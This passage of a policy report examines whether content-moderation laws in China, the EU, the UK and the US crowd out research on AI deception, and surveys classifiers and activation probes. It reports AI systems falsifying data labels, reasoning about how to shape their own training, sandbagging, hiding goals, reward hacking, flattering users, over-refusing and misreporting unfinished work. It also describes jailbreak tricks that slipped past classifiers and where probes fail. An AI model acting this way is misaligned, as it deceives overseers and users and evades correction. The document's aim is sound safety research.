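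Records of transfers between teams, especially of post-training engineers, would also help, as would an estimate of how those engineers divide their hours. Researchers made a similar estimate for quality reporting at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The best evidence of what a company would have done without a law would be a hiring plan from before the law passed. If the company then cancelled planned posts for deception researchers to pay for compliance staff, outsiders could measure the loss. They would still have to check that the plan was serious, since OpenAI had also planned to give its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power.

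Companies don't publish any of this. Some of it would reveal their research plans to competitors, and a log of refused safety requests would be very useful to anyone suing them. Strauss and colleagues face a similar problem with data on how people use AI products, and propose giving accredited auditors confidential access while protecting companies from some legal liability. An auditor with similar access to staffing and computing records could publish a few totals, such as the hours post-training engineers spent on each kind of work, without naming any project.

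## What different laws ask for: China, Europe and the United States

AI companies keep their staffing records private, but the laws they must obey are public and differ widely in what they require companies to look for. China makes chatbot companies test in great detail for forbidden content but has no binding national rule on models that deceive their developers. The European Union and California have rules on both. If content rules displace deeper investigation, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

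### China's test for chatbots

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other media to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm. A company that finds its model has produced illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

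A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is officially only a recommendation, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine AI companies, reports that regulators use it to judge whether companies have complied with the binding rules. Companies that break those rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and their services can be suspended and removed from app stores.

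The 2024 version, which the national standard replaced, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion and damaging the country's image. The rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The company writes its own bank of test questions and draws a random sample from it.

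| What the questions test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. The company must also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable.

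Much of this is work for policy writers and reviewers, but getting a model to refuse 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another takes post-training engineers, who could also study deception. Nothing in the three tests would reveal deception of the developer. Even if a company added some questions about it, a pass mark of 90 percent would be far too loose. In Apollo Research's simulation, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain on average

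1,000 × 17 / 10,000 = 1.7

false labels, and the standard tolerates 100 failures.

Chinese companies must also label generated content. Each file's metadata must include a tag marking it as AI-generated, codes for the provider and the distributor, and an identification number from each. This is ordinary engineering and seems unlikely to displace much research on hidden objectives.

Chinese officials have so far considered deeper model failures only in non-binding documents. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft standard from Shanghai that lists deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but a later article requires tests only for whether a model can help with cyberattacks. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the government calls on developers to test regularly for signs that they could lose control of a model. A recommended national standard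 on evaluating alignment is under review.

### Content duties in California, Brussels and London

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps against sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

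The law is narrow, and a company could probably comply with a classifier, a few screens of text and a yearly count. Like OpenAI's figure for police referrals, the count wouldn't show whether the system was identifying more of the people in danger.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more open-ended work. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health or children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. A risk assessment under this law could cover a chatbot that misleads the public, but would not cover a model that misleads only its developers.

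Britain's Online Safety Act, whose main duties took effect in 2025, requires services to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Parliament wrote it for social media and search engines, but Ofcom, the regulator, said in late 2024 that it also covered chatbots that let users share content with each other, search several websites or generate pornography.

Social media companies have had such duties for longer than AI companies. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that platforms are reorganising moderation as a compliance function, like those in banks, because regulators and auditors want standard procedures and records they can check. But whether a post is a threat or a joke often depends on context, which is hard to fit into a standard category. A platform may therefore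 become easier to audit without making better decisions.

This is Power's argument about audits applied to speech, and it describes a change within moderation. Keller does not measure how many people moved from one job to another, and social media platforms had no teams looking for hidden objectives, so they could not have cut any. Still, a similar change at an AI company could matter for deception, because moderators would probably have less time to follow up cases that fit no category.

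### Laws that reach deeper failures

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

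The Code is unusually specific about how companies should investigate their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must test models with methods at least as good as the best available, and must minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers. One method it mentions is model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with enough time and access. That access may include the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. A company that follows these instructions will need people who study deception.

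The main duties of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. Before or at each release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did.

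SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This partly solves the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, that a duty to act on bad news makes a company reluctant to look for it. A company can run as many of these tests as it likes without having to report the deception they provoke. Astra's false labels would not have counted as a reportable incident. But a company may have to report the same behaviour if it finds it in its ordinary logs, so it still has some reason to avoid examining them closely.

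New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to SB 53 but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. According to the Future of Life Institute, from 2028 large developers must hire an auditor every year who has no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of advanced models. But the audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

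| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must look for | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Forbidden content | 5% of turnover, through related laws |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Illegal content and harm to the public | 6% of turnover |
| Online Safety Act | Main duties in force | Illegal content and harm to children | 10% of turnover |
| SB 243 | In force | Self-harm content and sexual content for minors | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater |
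| EU AI Act | In force for these models | Systemic risks, including loss of control | 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk, including evasion of oversight | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | $3 million for repeat violations |

The largest fines are for content failures. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act, $600 million under the AI Act and $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company might fear bad publicity more than any of these fines. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how much effort goes into each task depends on the relative rewards. Even if a legislature requires companies to search for deception, they may still put more effort into content if the fines for content failures are much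 larger.

### What companies did as the deadlines approached

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. It also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release.

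The dates support this better for some companies than for others. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older voluntary policy, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and last updated it in March 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta updated their frameworks in April 2026. But xAI's framework dates from August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and OpenAI's from April 2025, before the EU finished its Code.

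Some of the new material concerns deeper failures. Meta added loss of control as a category of risk, and Google DeepMind greatly expanded its section on misalignment. Anthropic's compliance document sets out two levels of risk from sabotage and loss of control, based on a model's autonomy and how sophisticated its deception is. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out. So the legal duty seems to have led Anthropic to write about more risks than it had covered voluntarily.

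The same companies were also weakening their promises to stop work. Google DeepMind's first framework committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind, its second said that a response might involve a pause, and the latest versions contain no commitment to pause. Meta's framework once instructed it to stop development at the highest level of risk, but now instructs it to develop with mitigations. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and dropped that promise. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, which may have made strict promises less attractive, but competition is at least as likely a reason. The Future of Life Institute says that some of the companies cited their competitors.

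A company that publishes longer documents hasn't necessarily investigated more. The Index also counts papers and other published work relevant to extreme risks, and its figures for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta add up as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety publications | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 |

At the 2026 rate, the four companies would publish

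23 × 12 / 5 ≈ 55

in the full year. Their published research therefore did not fall in the first five months of SB 53 and SB 243. This is weak evidence against displacement, because researchers did much of the work in those papers before either law took effect. The count also changed hands. An independent researcher compiled it up to July 2025 and the Future of Life Institute extended it, perhaps with slightly different standards.

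The institute's reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its reviewers largely share that concern, so the low grades may partly reflect a high standard. The counts, dates and survey answers are more useful here than the grades.

### Z.ai as a test case

Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models and is called Z.ai outside China, is the only Chinese company that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The institute asked companies to describe any teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, and gave interpretability and dangerous-capability tests as examples. Z.ai named one team, the Safety Center, with "10+" technical staff. The team's purpose is "immediate product safety", which includes preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and building safety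 classifiers. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and work against scheming, but gave no headcount.

Z.ai commissioned no outside tests before releasing its model, and the institute found no publications by the company on extreme risks. In its recommendations, the institute described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It made the same criticism of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

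This is roughly what someone who believes in displacement would expect, but the rest of Z.ai's answers fit that view less well. The company reported that it manages the risk of scheming in models its own staff use, though less strictly than for public releases. It logs everything those models receive and produce, analyses the logs for unexpected attempts to take real-world actions, and monitors suspicious outputs live. It also appears to have reported a test for deceptive alignment (behaving well to hide a different aim) or autonomy. The test used task-specific fine-tuning, which means training a model to be good at a dangerous task to find out how bad the result could be.

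Z.ai made these claims in a questionnaire and has not published results to support them. The institute's review of companies' disclosures about scheming tests lists nothing for Z.ai. But if the answers are accurate, a team devoted to product safety does at least some work on deeper failures, and it probably analyses the same logs for strange behaviour that it uses to catch misuse.

In the Index, GLM-5.1 had the highest score of eight models, 0.94 out of 1, on a test of refusals based on government regulations and company policies. But it scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar, while every other model scored at least 0.75. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.1 refuses too much, which may be an effect of content rules.

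GLM-5.1 was much more likely to answer expert virology questions that it should have refused. It seems to have answered 98.4 percent of them. (The Index calls this figure a refusal rate but treats lower numbers as better, which makes sense only if it counts failures to refuse.) Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse, at 99.5 percent, so Chinese law can't be the main cause. But the result shows that a model can do very well on regulated content and badly on a danger that the regulations barely mention.

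On MASK, which measures how often a model lies when a prompt puts pressure on it, GLM-5.1 lied less than most.

| Model | Score on refusal test | Lies under pressure | Company's safety publications since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 9.9% | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.94 | 15.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.86 | 17.1% | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.78 | 32.6% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.86 | 38.5% | 4 |
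| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.77 | 48.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.77 | 53.8% | 40 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 | 58.6% | 0 |

Publishing safety research, even a lot of it, is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for producing a model that resists pressure to lie. Z.ai's model may have scored well because it declined to answer, which doesn't count as lying. A low rate of lying under pressure also doesn't show whether a model has a hidden objective.

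### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. While reading transcripts of routine tests, two researchers at Apollo Research noticed that it sometimes thought about how its actions would affect its later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, call this update-aware reasoning. In some cases the model reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training.

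The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with a bad goal could reason the same way, behaving well throughout training so that the goal survived, then pursuing it after release. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to work out what its graders would reward.

No content test in the Chinese standard would detect this, because the answers could all be acceptable. Z.ai may have missed it because its safety staff were busy with content, but it may also have noticed it and kept quiet, or considered it harmless. GLM models are also unusually easy for outsiders to examine, because Z.ai publishes their weights and users can read their reasoning.

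OpenAI reported something related in one of its training runs. By the end of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), one from Apollo Research and the other from OpenAI, discusses the problem. OpenAI has content duties and lawsuits of its own and still had people studying its training runs and publishing what they found, though it also has far more money than Z.ai.

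Other outsiders found more ordinary faults. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated instructions in some tests by the security company Irregular. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards against hacking between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their findings call for some caution. If they are right, Z.ai's content work had not produced strong safeguards even against misuse, at least outside the categories Chinese regulators test.

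However, Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

### Explanations other than content law

Z.ai differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in much more than the law. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a commanding American lead in resources. A company with less computing power may spend nearly all of it on catching up, and would probably do so even without content rules. Alibaba, which has the same legal duties as Z.ai but is much larger, produced four safety publications, which is consistent with size explaining the difference.

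According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no safety publications and shows no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Size can't explain this, since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion. The same is true of Mistral's publications and safety team. Chinese content rules can't be the reason at either company, because Mistral is French and xAI isn't based in China either. xAI, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek all have leaders who haven't made this research a priority, whereas Anthropic's founders started the company partly to do it.

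Chinese companies may also do more safety work than they publish. The Future of Life Institute suggests that they make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. Publishing a paper on model deception may help a Western company impress customers, recruits and legislators, while a Chinese company might gain less and risk drawing official attention to a fault.

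Researchers in China study deception by AI models, but many work outside the companies that run popular chatbots. The state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for strategic deception, scheming and self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Content duties might have pushed such work out of companies and into public laboratories. But other governments also fund it, including Britain's through its AI Security Institute, so this split may have little to do with content law.

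China is a poor natural experiment because all its large chatbot companies have the same duties, so none of them can serve as a comparison group, and companies abroad differ in wealth, strategy and culture. The Interim Measures do, however, exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A better study would compare research on deception at those organisations with research at similar-sized companies that run public chatbots, before and after August 2023. If the research fell only at the chatbot companies, that would be much better evidence of displacement than the fact that Z.ai has about ten safety staff.

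## How moderation work can help detect deception

Moderation work may produce tools that also help a company detect deception. Since early 2025, engineers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made classifiers and activation probes efficient enough to run on every conversation, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons and hacking. Researchers who study deception use the same kinds of tools. The main obstacle to using the same tools for both purposes is labeling the examples, because people can usually agree on whether a text explains how to make a nerve agent but often disagree about what a model was trying to do.

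### How engineers train the tools

Anthropic's content classifiers are themselves language models. The company writes down what is allowed and what is forbidden, in a document it calls a constitution, and has models generate example conversations to match. For each example, the classifier outputs a probability p that the conversation is harmful, and engineers adjust it to reduce

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

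where y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. If the conversation is harmful and p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Engineers can train an activation probe with the same loss. The probe takes very little compute to run, because its inputs are activations the chatbot has already computed.

A probe gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word), but the label usually describes the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards calling the shared opening 50 percent likely to be harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving each token's loss a weight that depends on the probe's score z for that token:

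weight of token t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

A harmless opening gets a low score and therefore almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. The scores are also averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

A model might work honestly for hours and then misreport one result, so labeling small pieces of its record could help detect deception. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model divide records of AI agents at work into single requests, actions or explanations and label each one. They trained a probe for Reflection AI on more than a million of these pieces. It caught 93.1 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text, at a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless records.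 Researchers could label false reports in the same way if they could tell which reports were false.

### Misuse probes in production

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. It made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and raised the chatbot's running cost by 23.7 percent. Attackers could also get around it by scattering a harmful question through computer code and asking the model to reassemble the question, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which seemed harmless when the answer was checked on its own.

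Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first replaced the message classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. This took 50 percent more compute than the old system. They then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe scores every conversation, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go on to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05 percent of requests.

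The probe's clearest benefit was the lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073 percent of real requests, so most of the fall from 0.38 percent had nothing to do with probes. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts at the new system. At the older system's rate they would have found

198,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

so the new system may be harder to break, but the difference could also be luck.

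In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using examples that security experts had written or labelled. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt worked acceptably on short requests. When an attacker buried a request in a huge amount of code, averaging diluted the signal and the probe missed almost all of these requests. Probes that used the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead did much better.

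| Error rate | Simple averaging probe | Google DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

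The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for the clear cases and the language model for the rest, although the margins of error overlap. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness.

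Some of the people behind these systems had worked on deeper failures. Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-wrote Anthropic's paper. Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's, had earlier helped write Apollo Research's 2025 paper on probes for deception. Researchers first used linear probes to study what neural networks represent, and moderation engineers adopted them later. So the skills transfer, at least from deeper research to moderation. But we can't tell from the author lists what Leike and Chughtai would otherwise have worked on, so moderation may still be taking researchers away from deception.

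### Labels for deception

The simplest way to get labelled examples of deception is to tell a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. Apollo Research's 2025 paper tested whether linear probes could detect strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on a pair of contrasting instructions can perform well but also fail in straightforward cases and flag honest answers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in how well the probes performed. A single general-purpose probe improved only slightly on earlier ones, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception helped about three times as much. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each, much as content moderation has separate policies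 for weapons and self-harm.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the question of intent. They define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes is false, and train their probes on cases where the conversation reveals the truth. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed, anyone can label the statement without guessing at a motive. Most of their 163,016 training examples come from existing collections of questions and answers, to which they added an exchange such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. A check by a stronger model suggested that fewer than 1 percent of the labels were wrong.

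They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. The usual score for such a detector, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing scores 50 percent. On one set of tasks, the best probe scored 98.7 percent, and the best language model that read the agent's actions scored 97.7 percent. The gap was wider when both could falsely flag only 1 percent of innocent steps, which is the comparison that matters most in practice. There, the best probe on one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps. But the language models weren't shown the agents' chains of thought, which often reveal such plans. The agents were also following instructions, and a model that deceives because of something it learned in training might have different activations.

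Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of them, the probes separated false denials from true ones with scores of 90.4 to 99.7 percent. The lowest score was 63 percent, for a model trained to sandbag in mathematics. Another model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to business customers and only 2 percent of those to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent in each case. One explanation is that the model does not represent itself as having the goal while it is serving free users. A company that tested the model only in the free-user setting would probably conclude that it was honest.

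A simpler method did about as well as the most elaborate probe on these eight models. Researchers can ask a model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". This method had a median score of 91.3 percent, against 90.8 percent for the probe. Activation probes may therefore add less than the best scores suggest, at least for detecting hidden goals.

China's content rules may have supplied one of the most realistic tests of deception detection. Models developed there often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects, even when they answer the same question truthfully on another attempt. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected true and false answers to 90 such questions. Using probes, they distinguished the true answers from the false ones with scores of at least 98 percent on every model except the smallest. If the false answers came from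 the content rules, the rules taught models to mislead users and also gave researchers unusually natural examples of deception, since nobody trained these models for research on lying.

Reward hacking is probably easier to label than a hidden goal, because an investigator can check whether a model rewrote the tests it was supposed to pass. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this cheating and probes that detect it in real time. Engineers can confirm many of the alarms, so misuse probes may need less adaptation for reward hacking than for any other deeper failure.

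### How many alerts would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a chatbot has one million interactions and deceives someone in 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the deceptive interactions and falsely flags 1 percent of the honest ones would produce

0.90 × 100 = 90 true alerts

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alerts

so only 90 of 10,089 alerts, or 0.9 percent, would be right. If each alert took a reviewer six minutes, checking them all would take about 1,000 hours, half a year's work for one person.

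Moderation engineers have faced this problem for longer, because attacks are also rare. One solution is to give false alarms more weight when choosing a detector's threshold. Kramár and colleagues did this for their probe, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack. The other solution is to check the first detector's alerts with a second detector. The last row of the table assumes that the second detector keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the first detector's.

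| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One stage, 0.05% false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Two stages | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The middle row is optimistic, because reducing false alarms usually means missing more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified work that had an AUROC of 97.9 percent. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification when it raised false alarms on 2 percent of neutral steps, but only 18.9 percent when the false alarm rate was reduced to 1 percent.

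Two stages look more promising, and Anthropic's experience gives some reason to think their errors can be partly independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, so combining them corrected more mistakes. But the second stage also needs a way to find the truth. A model checking for weapons advice can read the answer, and a model checking an agent's claim that it ran a test can look in the log. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the conversation may contain nothing that shows whether the denial is true, and a human reviewer could be equally unable to tell.

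The share of a detector's alerts that are correct depends on how common deception is, as well as on the detector. If deception were as common as Astra's falsification of labels in Apollo Research's simulation, a million interactions would include 1,700 deceptive ones, and about 13 percent of alerts from the first detector in the table would be correct. Probes may therefore be most useful in high-risk settings, such as an AI company's own research, where there are fewer interactions to check and more reason to look at each alert.

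### What users notice

Ordinary use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI has reasoning models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and then work out whether ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI uses only conversations from people whose settings allow this. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

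In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated before ChatGPT admitted this. A content filter would have let every message through. The method also works better when a better model does the search, since GPT-5 found more real faults than OpenAI's older reasoning models did.

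However, a doubling helps only modestly when faults are rare. If deception were also twice as common in these conversations, about 98 percent of the conversations flagged by the detector in the example above would still be false alarms. The method also depends on someone being upset, and a user who never learns that the data labels are false has no reason to complain.

Some moderation work also teaches testers to judge a whole conversation instead of single messages. OpenAI tests its models on mental-health conversations that run over several turns, because a reply that would be harmless on its own may be the tenth in a row to encourage a delusion. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the company's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which conversations are worth evaluating. Agents that work alone for hours need to be judged in a similar way, because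 each step can be permitted while the steps together get around a restriction. After incidents with one such model, OpenAI paused its internal use, built new tests from the incidents, and began monitoring where whole sequences of actions were leading. Improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

The best-known case in which an ordinary complaint was traced to a cause in training is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered people and agreed with almost anything, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

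OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The assessment was early, but it identified a specific fault in training that no filter on individual answers would have revealed.

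OpenAI had also missed warnings from some expert testers, who said before the release that the model felt slightly off. It had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it, so it released the model. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. User feedback therefore helped cause the fault, hid it during testing, and then exposed it once enough people complained publicly.

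Before this episode, OpenAI had mostly used tests for deception to track progress and hadn't let them directly block a release. Afterward, it promised to treat deception, along with hallucination and personality, as a possible reason not to launch, even when the evidence was hard to measure. A complaint about the model's manners seems to have given deception researchers more influence, although it didn't give them a new detection tool.

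### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only what its labels describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains a method developed by Anthropic's researchers that needs no labels. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about what was in the activation.

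Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Automated investigators given these descriptions also did better at finding faults researchers had planted in a model. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so a description can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

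Labels still help when they exist. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons as detectors without training them. The neurons usually recognised harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A company might therefore use label-free tools to discover an unfamiliar fault, then collect examples of it and train a probe that takes little compute to run to detect further cases.

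*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

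### Company policy or legal duty

None of these tools is known to have come from a content moderation duty. Anthropic built its classifiers under its own policy on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and published the first version before California's chatbot laws or the EU's Code of Practice existed. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching the outside hackers it pays at finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it succeeded in October. OpenAI searches real conversations to check its models against its own rules, and public complaints prompted its investigation of GPT-4o. Hollinsworth and colleagues work at the research organisation FAR.AI and had a grant from Coefficient Giving.

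Google DeepMind's probes are a less certain case. Kramár and colleagues published their results about five months after the EU's duties on systemic risks, with a Code that names cyberattacks, began to apply. They present the work as protection against misuse and cite Google's own safety framework. The EU law may have strengthened the case for funding the work, but its duties on systemic risks are not content moderation duties.

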